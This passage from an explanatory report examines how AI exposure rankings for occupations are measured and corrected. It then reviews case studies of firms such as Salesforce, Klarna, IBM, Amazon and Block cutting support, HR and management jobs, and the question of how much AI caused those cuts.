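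The correction also shrinks the apparent effect of AI on employment. With Anthropic's measure, Yin and Ogut estimate that employment fell by 0.14 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra exposure (roughly the gap between a typical occupation and a clearly more exposed one). After reweighting, the estimate is 0.01 points, which is 93 percent smaller. Reweighting reduces the estimate by 42 percent with Microsoft's measure, which is based on users who are more like the workforce as a whole.

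There is good evidence that the makeup of Claude's users affects the ranking. The share of consumer conversations about computer work rose from 28 to 36 percent between December 2024 and August 2025, then fell to 32 percent by February 2026. Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, during the rise. Over the whole 14 months, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking, though their work can't have changed that much in so short a time.

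Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund and found that allocating it by a ranking based on Claude's users would send 39 percent of the money to occupations that aren't exposed under the reweighted ranking. Most people in those occupations have degrees and above-median wages.

### Does the correction remove too much?

Suppose one office has 100 developers and another has 100 clerks, all with the same AI subscription. The developers send 940 requests a day because AI is good at their work. The clerks send 80 because it can't open their payroll system. The developers' ratio of requests to workers is about 12 times the clerks', and dividing by it removes the difference that an exposure measure should detect.

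Now suppose AI suits both jobs equally well, but the clerks' employer bought only a few subscriptions. The clerks again send 80 requests a day and the ratios are the same as before, but this time it is right to divide by them. The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

In the survey of workers, computer workers were 2.6 times as likely as office workers to have used generative AI at work. Computer occupations have about 12 times as many Claude conversations per job as office occupations. Some of the gap in Claude use therefore reflects a broader difference in AI use. Yin and Ogut also find that the occupations overrepresented on Claude and Copilot tend to be those where workers report more AI use. The remaining factor of about 4.5 could come from developers using AI more heavily than other users, or from Claude being especially popular with programmers.

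The correction also fits Anthropic's measure badly. Dividing by the ratio makes sense if a score rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but Anthropic only checks whether a task has reached 100 uses. A task with 100,000 uses counts no more than one with 100 if people use Claude for both in the same way. Developers' heavy use can raise their score only by getting more of their rarer tasks over the threshold. If the ratio for computer programmers were 9.4, like that of computer occupations in general, the correction would cut their exposure from 75 percent to 8 percent, which is hard to believe for the occupation whose main task is the one AI does most. The correction would also raise an occupation with 70 percent exposure and a ratio of 0.5 to 140 percent, but a share of tasks can't exceed 100 percent.

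The size of an occupation matters too. Some measures consist of nothing but an occupation's share of conversations, and Yin and Ogut acknowledge that their correction turns such a measure into a list of occupations by number of jobs:

conversation share ÷ (conversation share ÷ job share) = job share

Ranking occupations by size alone would put the largest first whatever AI could do. Anthropic's measure also includes the task ratings, so its correction doesn't go that far. Still, cashiers rank among the top three, which suggests that size strongly affects the new order.

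Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range. That works only if the tasks people choose to do with AI within an occupation skew the results in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. They say nobody can check this with current data, because no survey records how a representative sample of workers divides its time among the tasks used in the Claude data.

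Yin and Ogut's objection is stronger than their reweighted list. Claude's records leave out customer service representatives whose employers use another company's AI and clerks whose jobs no longer exist, so they are weak evidence that AI suits programming better than clerical work. But the reweighted list isn't good evidence for the opposite order either. The one result that holds on both lists is the high rank of customer service, which is second on Anthropic's and at the top of Yin and Ogut's.

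### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' four categories

Of the five measures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined in August 2026, three are theoretical: the 2023 ratings, a similar set with GPT-3.5 as the rater, and an older measure based on a survey about the abilities that jobs require. The other two are Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures of actual use. The Bureau proceeded as follows:

1. It ranked the occupations within each source by the share of other occupations that scored lower, which put all five sources on the same scale.
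2. For each occupation it took the median of the three theoretical ranks. If those were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the result was 0.90.
3. It did the same with the two ranks based on use, where the median is simply the average.
4. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases together, sorted the occupations by these two numbers into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

According to TechInformed, the very high category contains 206 of the 831 occupations, or about a quarter. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in it, so the category is too broad to show which comes first.

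Taking the median limits the effect of any one outlying source, and Microsoft's data partly offset Claude's bias toward programmers. But the five sources are not fully independent. The GPT-3.5 ratings follow the 2023 method, and Anthropic's measure gives zero to any task that got a zero in 2023. If the 2023 raters misjudged a type of work, three of the five sources would share the mistake.

The Bureau also warns that the theoretical sources all assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and that the categories only compare occupations with each other. An occupation could stay in the moderate category even if AI learned to do twice as much of its work, as long as AI also improved at the work of other occupations. The Bureau doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation or present the categories as a forecast of employment.

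### Do the rankings depend on the model that rates the tasks?

Measured exposure depends heavily on which AI model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate the same tasks using the 2023 method. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the three economists reported that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across four models.

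Exposure ratings can depend heavily on which AI model assigns them. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Newer models may give higher ratings because AI has improved, but GPT-5 and Claude are both recent and still differ by about 30 points. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes economists who call the method circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own effects. They recommend that researchers report results from several models.

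Even a single model's exposure ratings can vary. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, changed more than 20 percent of the ratings. That share fell below 1.6 percent when the model was also given news reports, research abstracts and facts about the occupation to consult.

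The order of occupations is more stable than their overall level of exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure differently, by how well AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning. Three models rated about 17,900 tasks, and the overall level of exposure depended on which model did the rating. The ratings largely matched on which broad groups were most and least exposed, but individual occupations could get quite different scores. A claim that "half of all jobs are highly exposed" is therefore less reliable than a claim that office workers are more exposed than construction workers. Comparing clerks with programmers is harder because both are near the top, where small differences in ratings can reverse their order.

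Part of the disagreement comes from a scoring convention rather than from the raters. The 2023 ratings give half a point to tasks that would need extra software, a value nobody measured. With that half point, the theoretical exposure of Ruth's job was 42.5 percent. With no credit for those tasks it would be 20 percent, because only the reports would count. With full credit it would be 65 percent, which is the 26 of her 40 hours that AI could do.

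In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues applied the same change to the whole economy. Seven models rated nearly 18,800 occupation-task pairs, assuming a current AI agent that can use a browser and ordinary office programs with the worker's own login. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations with more than 50 percent exposure.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | New ratings |
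|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Whether the new ratings show more or less exposure than the old ones depends on which row of the table you compare. The order of occupations also changes. The new ranking closely follows the 2023 one with half credit (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order), but the correlation falls to 0.54 with no credit.

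This choice matters a lot for office work. In the new ratings, exposure for office and administrative support is well below its 2023 figure, one of the largest drops of any group, while exposure for legal work and for business and finance is higher. It rises from 53 to 86 percent for paralegals and from 50 to 89 percent for market research analysts. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the ratings to match actual use of Claude, which overrepresents the kinds of work Claude's users do, so the drop for clerks is probably too large. The models that did the rating were also fairly small and may have underestimated what the strongest AI can do.

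But clerical work may lose points because raters were told to reserve the "extra software" category for tasks that depend on reliable access to a company's internal databases, approvals and compliance checks, as much of payroll, billing and record-keeping does. Unlike a coding agent working in a project's folder, a payroll agent needs a connection to the payroll system and permission to change its records. For many clerks, exposure depends on whether their employer has built that connection.

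## What happened when firms automated back-office work?

Exposure ratings give much clerical work a lower score because AI would need access to a company's internal systems. Several large firms have built that access for customer support and HR, and AI now answers most of their routine questions. The firms also reduced jobs, mostly by leaving posts empty or buying less work from contractors. Two of the four firms below had to change their approach after relying on AI too heavily. In accounting, the best evidence so far is about AI that helps accountants while people still check the results.

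### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells customer-management software and AI agents called Agentforce, which it also runs on its own help site. In a 2025 podcast interview, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* quotes his explanation: "I need less heads." ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reports that AI had by then handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, and people had handled about as many over the same period.

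Salesforce describes the change more gently. It says the support team shrank "through attrition and redeployment," meaning that it didn't replace some people who left and moved others to new work. Some support engineers now evaluate the AI's answers. After a year on the help site, Agentforce was resolving 63 percent of customers' questions, and customers were about as satisfied as with human agents. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can lose 4,000 posts without dismissing 4,000 people. But Salesforce says it redeployed only hundreds of people, so redeployment can't explain most of the 4,000.

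Salesforce's support figures give only a rough idea of how much of the cut AI made possible. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Agentforce had handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year, while support cases had fallen by 8 percent, or more than 170,000. That is about one case fewer for every 18 conversations. AI probably prevented more cases than that, because Salesforce's customer base was growing. But many of the conversations may have replaced a search through the help pages rather than a call to a person.

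The 8 percent fall in Salesforce's support cases doesn't explain the 44 percent fall in its support staff. The two figures may cover different periods, and AI may help the remaining staff handle cases faster. Salesforce may also have wanted a smaller support team anyway, and it has a reason to credit AI agents because it sells them.

Salesforce has since invested more in automated support, agreeing in June 2026 to buy Fin, which makes an AI agent for customer service, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). *Salesforce Cuts Costs as Stock Slides. Is the Turnaround Case Real?* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that employees described another round of layoffs in internal messages in November, but that the company has not confirmed it. A round in August reportedly affected the data product Tableau, the training site Trailhead and the events team.

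### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that outside contractors employed those agents. Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. It expected to pay the contractors $40 million less that year than it had budgeted.

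By May 2025 Siemiatkowski was saying that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing its own remote agents, who log in when they want to work, "in an Uber-type of setup." It hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand contract agents it still used, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna's chatbot kept most of the work, although people often say the company gave up on AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The trade publication CX Dive reported that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Both can be true, because savings measured against a budget or a forecast don't require spending to fall. Klarna had 114 million active users,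 32 percent more than a year earlier, so its spending per user fell by about 10 percent. The chatbot was already running in 2024, so that comparison misses its first savings, but a 10 percent fall is still modest for a chatbot that handles two-thirds of inquiries.

Klarna has brought people back to customer service as gig workers. They are often its own customers, who earn extra money by answering other customers' questions. Siemiatkowski said in early 2026 that AI would answer the easy questions and human service would be part of a "VIP experience," CX Dive reported. Mark Muro, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has studied how AI threatens jobs such as customer service, which have helped people move from low-paid work toward HR or management, according to The New York Times. Hourly gig work answering chats is unlikely to help people make that move.

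Klarna's headcount is a poor measure of support jobs because it never included the contract agents. Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen 49 percent since late 2022, largely because it didn't replace people who left, while revenue doubled. Its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has also cited a larger fall, from 7,000 to 3,000, and credited AI. That fall seems to include the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022, and he told CBS News that AI had nothing to do with those layoffs. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption* reports that engineers have lost fewer jobs than other staff, which fits the view that coders are safer, at least at Klarna.

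### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). The Finance Sector Union took the case to the workplace tribunal. Its members said that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones (Finance Sector Union, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*).

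In August the bank gave in. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

Even the bank's own figure does not seem to justify its original decision to cut 45 jobs. Forty-five people on Australia's standard 38-hour week work 1,710 hours a week. If 2,000 fewer calls a week made all 45 unnecessary, each call must have taken about 51 minutes of staff time. Agents also spend time between calls and on paperwork, but not that much. Unless the bank was counting on other savings, it probably cut more jobs than the bot could yet replace.

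The case is small, since Commonwealth Bank had about 2,400 contact center staff, and the bank still cut jobs elsewhere. In February 2026 it cut about 300 jobs, most of them in technology, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*. That month the bank also announced a three-year, A$90 million program to retrain staff and help them move to other roles (Commonwealth Bank, 2026). The union counted another 119 job cuts in April, including managers who visit customers to arrange home loans (Preston, 2026, *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push*). iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported another round of cuts in 2026.

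The bank that had to keep its phone staff has been cutting technology staff, whereas economists worried about clerks would expect clerical jobs to go first. AI may not be the reason. In 2025 the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after it had dismissed hundreds of workers in Australia, though it denies that the 176 roles are going overseas.

### IBM's HR department

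IBM comes closest to what the back-office view predicts. In 2017 it gave its staff AskHR, a chatbot that answered questions about benefits, but almost nobody used it. HR chief Nickle LaMoreaux told Fortune (2024) that in 2018 IBM stopped HR staff from answering questions from its 21,000 frontline managers, who had to use the chatbot instead.

By 2024 AskHR had automated 765,000 tasks and cut the HR operating budget by 40 percent, according to Fortune. IBM was only then moving it to generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, so an older kind of chatbot and the rule that took away the alternative must have produced much of the saving. The HR budget also leaves out managers' time. If each of the 21,000 managers spent one extra hour a month on questions that HR used to answer, that would equal the work of about 120 full-time people.

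IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna said in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees and that the company had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople (Shibu, in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). By then AskHR was handling 94 percent of routine HR tasks, such as providing pay statements. Krishna added that total employment had risen, though IBM didn't specify when the HR cuts took place, SHRM reported. By his account the new jobs were different from the ones AI had taken over, although Information Age has described IBM as rehiring after it automated HR.

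A few hundred jobs are a tiny part of a company with about 270,000 employees. IBM had also decided in advance which work to automate first. In 2023, Krishna named repetitive white-collar work and promised not to get rid of a single programmer, according to Tech.co. He made that promise before coding agents worked well, and IBM sells software, so it has more use for extra programmers than for extra HR clerks. The case is good evidence that a firm can shrink HR with AI while hiring programmers, but weaker evidence that AI couldn't have done the programmers' work.

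LaMoreaux announced in February 2026 that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including junior software developers. Bloomberg reported that new HR staff would step in where the chatbots fell short.

### When AI helps the person doing the work

The firms' own accounts can't show what would have happened without AI. Two field studies give better evidence on this, but both measured the effects of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

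*Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant to different teams at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with similar agents who didn't yet.

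With the AI assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Newer and weaker agents gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, and it seems to have spread the best agents' habits to the rest.

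The study didn't measure job losses, but if the number of questions stayed the same, roughly 87 agents with the assistant could do the work of 100 without it. The company could then cut 13 jobs, answer customers sooner, or let the team shrink as people left. This gain is much smaller than the savings firms report from chatbots that answer customers on their own, though the assistant was built on a model from before ChatGPT.

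The main study of accounting is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Chloe Xie of MIT and Jung Ho Choi of Stanford. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI served 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't, and shifted about 8.5 percent of their time, or roughly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to client communication and quality checks. In the firms' records, AI use was associated with closing the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and with ledgers that were 12 percent more detailed.

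The 55 percent figure probably overstates AI's effect. Accountants who already handle many clients have more reason to try AI, and a survey can't separate that from AI's effect. The evidence for faster closing is more convincing because it comes from the companies' books. Choi and Xie also found that experienced accountants were better at knowing when to step in, using the AI's confidence estimate for each transaction. Nobody was stepping in during the freight company's month-end closing, and the duplicate tire bill went through every month.

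### When a firm can hand over a whole process

Klarna's chatbot and IBM's AskHR did more than help, because they finished cases with no person involved. A firm can usually automate a process from start to finish only if it meets four conditions:

- **Standard inputs.** Many Klarna customers only want to know whether they have paid, and the answer is in Klarna's own records.
- **Few exceptions.** Most requests for a pay statement are alike. Disputes about a missing bonus are not.
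- **A cheap way to catch errors.** An employee who gets the wrong vacation balance will usually complain. A supplier that has been paid twice may not.
- **A person to take the rest.** Commonwealth Bank was about to cut its phone staff while calls were, by the union's account, going up.

Exceptions limit savings the most, because they tend to be the cases that already took longest. Suppose the freight company gets 1,000 supplier invoices a month, and a clerk spends an average of 10 minutes on each. That takes 167 hours, which is about one full-time job. AI then handles 85 percent of the invoices and passes the clerk the other 150, which have missing order numbers or disputed quantities. These take 30 minutes each, three times the average.

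The clerk still has 4,500 minutes of work. AI has taken over 85 percent of the invoices but saved only 55 percent of the time:

time saved = 1 − (share of exceptions × how many times longer than average they take) = 1 − (0.15 × 3) = 0.55

The saving shrinks further if the clerk spends a minute checking each invoice that AI has handled.

| Share of invoices AI passes to the clerk | Clerk's time on them | Time saved | Time saved if the clerk checks the rest |
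|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,000 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 15% | 4,500 minutes | 55% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 1,500 minutes | 85% | 75.5% |

Automating 85 percent of invoices instead of 70 percent raises the saving from almost nothing to more than half a job. This may be why a firm can run a chatbot for years with little effect on staffing and then cut jobs quickly once the AI improves. The bottom of the table slightly overstates the savings, since the last 5 percent of invoices would probably be harder than the last 15 percent and take more than 30 minutes each.

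The effect on jobs also depends on the size of the office. The freight company has only one invoice clerk, so if software does 55 percent of the clerk's work, the company will probably give the clerk other tasks. A contractor with 100 clerks who only process invoices could manage with 45, or 54 if they also check the software's work.

### Work that firms had already sent abroad

Many of those contractors are in India and the Philippines, which do much of the world's outsourced office work. Their staff handle large numbers of similar cases for several clients, which makes their work easier to automate than a small firm's. But AI could also bring them more work. Most of the agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked in the Philippines, and the assistant made their written English more fluent. American or Australian firms that had kept their support at home because of language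 would now have less reason to do so.

Australian banks were still outsourcing work in 2026. Preston reported in April that Bendigo and Adelaide Bank had made agreements with Infosys and Genpact, two outsourcing companies with large workforces in India, that would affect its technology and business operations staff. The union estimated that the agreements could affect hundreds of people. In July the union lodged a complaint alleging that Commonwealth Bank had used sham redundancies to move jobs offshore. In both cases, Australian workers might lose jobs that AI has not automated, while back-office jobs in India increase.

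After Klarna brought in a chatbot, it needed about 1,000 fewer contract agents, but no layoffs appeared in its own figures because the agents worked for contractors. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the agents moved to the contractors' other clients, so nobody lost a job. Contractors could not move agents this way if most of their clients brought in chatbots.

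## Why have firms cut middle managers, and how much is due to AI?

Most cuts to middle management so far look like attempts to save money and undo years of fast hiring, and they began before AI could coordinate anyone's work. Since late 2025, a few firms have given AI as the reason. Salesforce and Klarna could point to conversations that AI handled instead of a person, but firms that cut managers rarely have similar evidence because nobody counts the meetings that AI made unnecessary. Amazon has the best public records, and in its home state it cut more software engineers than managers.

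### Fewer managers since before ChatGPT

Managers at 8,500 small firms supervised a little over three people each in 2019 and nearly six in 2025, according to data from the payroll company Gusto reported in Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises*. If everyone at these firms is either a manager or supervised by one, managers' share of staff fell from nearly a quarter to about 15 percent.

AI probably explains little of the cuts to middle management. Restaurants and other service businesses were the first to cut back on managers, when wages soared after the pandemic and interest rates rose. Many dismissed nobody and gave a departing manager's team to another manager. Half of the period had also passed before ChatGPT appeared.

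Gusto's figures are also only loosely about middle managers. Many small firms have a single level of management, so the figures mostly measure an increase in span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager.

The large technology companies also started early. Meta has been removing layers of management since 2023, which it called its "year of efficiency." In 2024, Google cut its vice president and manager roles by 10 percent, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced an effort to reduce the number of managers. When Microsoft cut 9,000 jobs in 2025, it said one goal was to have fewer layers of management. Axios concluded that it was "not totally clear" that AI was replacing managers' work, and that firms seemed to be saving money while they spent huge sums on AI.

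By 2025 flattening had spread well beyond these companies. In a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41 percent said their companies had trimmed management layers that year, according to *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). That is a share of employees, not of companies, so one big employer could account for many of the answers. The figure also doesn't show how many layers companies removed or why.

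### Amazon's 30,000 jobs

In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told employees in a published memo that the company was removing layers and reducing bureaucracy. She also called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed to be leaner to move quickly.

Many people took this to mean that AI had replaced the 14,000. Two days later Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least," and that the reason was culture. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up "with a lot more layers." Earlier in the year, though, he had told employees that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over time.

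Galetti announced about 16,000 more cuts in a second memo in January 2026. She gave the same reasons and didn't mention AI (Amazon, 2026).

Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* that Amazon had "laid off 14,000 middle managers." The two layoff notices Amazon had to file with Washington State, where it has its headquarters, contradict that. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, analyzed both notices, and CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* looked at the job titles in the second.

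| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate jobs cut worldwide | about 14,000 | about 16,000 |
| Jobs cut in Washington State | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| Software engineers in Washington | more than 600 | hundreds, the largest group |
| Managers in Washington | more than 500 manager-level titles | many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles |

Software engineers held about 26 percent of the Washington jobs that Amazon cut in the October round, and people with manager-level titles held about 22 percent. If the same 22 percent applied worldwide, Amazon would have cut about 3,000 managers, not 14,000. The true number could be higher, because the Seattle offices probably have more engineers than Amazon's other offices. It could also be lower, because some people with "manager" in their title, such as many product managers, don't supervise anyone.

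Amazon could still have become flatter if it cut managers at a higher rate than other staff. The October filing, which covers only the people who lost their jobs, lists about 3.6 other employees for each person with a manager's title. If Amazon had seven other employees for every manager before the cuts, it cut managers at about twice the rate of other staff. If it had 3.6, it became smaller but no flatter. The filing doesn't show which happened.

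The January job titles are better evidence of flattening. GeekWire found that many of the senior managers were in software and product teams, which suggests that Amazon was removing levels of oversight. Because these managers were also software workers, people could cite their job losses as evidence that AI will replace managers first or that it will replace coders first.

Amazon had ample reason to cut jobs regardless of what AI can do. Its corporate workforce tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cited, and it had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. In a memo announcing 9,000 of those cuts, Jassy explained that most of Amazon's businesses had added a lot of staff for several years.

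AI may also have contributed to the cuts by increasing firms' need for cash. KUOW's *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* noted that a smaller payroll frees up cash for Amazon's data centers. Severance delays the savings. For the October cuts, Amazon recorded a $1.8 billion severance charge in the quarter that ended in September, or about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 jobs.

### Block's plan to do without middle managers

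Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, has made the strongest claim that AI can replace managers, but it was cutting managers before it made that claim. In March 2025 Block laid off 931 people. It eliminated 80 management jobs and moved another 193 managers into jobs without staff to supervise, according to Layoffcheck's *Block Layoffs*. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told employees then that the company wasn't replacing people with AI.

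Eleven months later, in February 2026, he gave the opposite reason for a much larger cut. He told shareholders that Block would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees because a smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better." Fortune (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20 percent before the market opened the next day.

Critics replied that Block had simply hired too many people. Its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and it had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Dorsey admitted to overhiring but said that this explanation left out how much more complicated the business had become.

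Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told critics to "look at the data." She gave her figures to Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*:

| Year | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about $500,000 |
| 2024 | about $750,000 |
| 2025 | $1 million |
| 2026, if Block meets its targets | about $2 million |

The jump in the last row comes mostly from having fewer employees. Block expected its gross profit to grow by 18 percent in 2026. With about 60 percent of its employees left, gross profit per employee would rise by a factor of 1.18 ÷ 0.6, or 1.97. A company that had hired 4,000 people it didn't need would see the same jump after letting them go. The rise up to 2024 is no better evidence for AI, because Block's own AI agent, Goose, came into use only about 18 months before Ahuja spoke in March 2026.

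Ahuja's better evidence is that output per engineer had risen 40 percent since September 2025. If that is right, about 71 engineers could do what 100 did before, so Block could cut about 29 percent of its engineers without building less. But Block cut about 40 percent of the whole company, including many people who don't write code.

Neither Ahuja's figures nor the announcement showed how many of the 4,000 were managers. Some managers would lose their jobs in a cut that size even if AI did none of their work. Suppose the freight company has 120 staff and 20 managers, each supervising six people. Because business is bad, the company cuts the staff to 96. With six people per manager, it would need 16 managers, but it keeps only 12, who now supervise eight people each.

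A company might cut eight managers, four because it has fewer people to manage and four because each remaining manager takes on more people. Even if the chief executive credits AI with all eight cuts, AI can explain at most the four that came from larger teams, unless it is also the reason the company needs fewer staff. It may not explain even those four if the chief executive had wanted larger teams for years.

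After the layoffs Dorsey described how AI was supposed to take over from the managers. In an essay with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia, he argued that a manager's main job is to know what a team is doing and pass it up and down the company. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, plans and code are already on record. An AI system could use those records to keep a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the money is going. Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, would then have only three kinds of jobs:

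- Individual contributors, who are specialists and build one part of the system.
- "Directly responsible individuals," who own a problem for a limited time, such as too many shops leaving Square, and can take people from other teams to solve it.
- Player-coaches, who do the same work as their team and also help its members improve.

They wrote that "there is no need for a permanent middle management layer," but also that Block was in the early stages and parts of the plan would probably break before they worked. So Block cut the jobs before it had finished building the system meant to make them unnecessary. Under the plan, people still make the strategic decisions and train other people, while AI takes over passing on information and coordinating teams.

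Block has kept moving in that direction. In October Ahuja said AI agents could start to appear on companies' organization charts (Rogelberg 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

### Coordinators at Intuit and "measurers" at Cloudflare

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, announced 3,000 job cuts in May 2026, at about the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News reports connected the two. Its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was cutting "coordination-heavy roles" and excess layers of management. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, treat this as a rare case of a chief executive rejecting AI as a flattering explanation for layoffs.

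These are the tasks that AI is supposed to take over from managers. Companies can decide they have too many coordinators without having software to replace them, and they did so long before AI. If Intuit's chief executive had cited AI instead, the 3,000 cuts would have looked like strong support for the view that AI will automate management work before software engineering.

Cloudflare, an internet security company, is the best example of a firm that cut managers and back-office staff and kept its engineers. It laid off about 20 percent of its workforce while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers," by which he meant middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). He said that Cloudflare had kept its "builders,"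 such as engineers, and that sales staff were also fairly safe.

This is Prince's description, and he had an interest in presenting the layoffs as a plan for growth. But he also said Cloudflare had a record number of open positions, so it wasn't simply short of money. His account is weaker evidence that AI could already do the measurers' work. He may have believed that it soon would, or that the company had too many measurers anyway.

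Goldman also lists Meta, Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, among the firms whose restructuring set off the debate about flatter companies. Being on that list doesn't show that AI caused the cuts. Meta, for example, began flattening its organization before the arrival of the AI agents that people now credit with making it possible.

### Gartner's forecast comes due

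In 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2026 a fifth of organizations would use AI to cut more than half of their middle managers. People have often cited the forecast as evidence that this was already happening. Roytburg cited it slightly differently in October 2025, saying these organizations would cut half of their management *layers*.

Gartner's forecast has almost certainly failed. It required one firm in five to cut about half of its middle managers, far more than nearly all the well-known cuts. Google cut its managers and vice presidents by 10 percent, and explained the cut without citing AI. Block may have cut as deeply as Gartner forecast, but it is a widely covered exception. In June 2026 Goldman described flattening as far from mainstream, because most organizations were still in the early stages of adopting AI and many lacked the systems to automate coordination.

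Leaders still mostly talk about these cuts as something they expect to happen. In a survey published in October 2026, the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 775 leaders in several countries how AI would change their organizations. Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*, reports that 38 percent expected fewer middle managers, 36 percent expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, and only 4 percent expected cuts among top executives. The Conference Board asked whether leaders expected fewer managers, not whether they expected half as many, so Gartner's forecast could still be wrong even if all 38 percent are right.

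Nobody can check the forecast exactly, because the official statistics don't count middle managers. If a fifth of all organizations had cut half of their middle managers, it would be hard to hide, though some firms may have done so quietly.

### The case for AI washing

AI washing means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Companies have a good reason to do it, as Block's share price showed. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than admitting to money problems.

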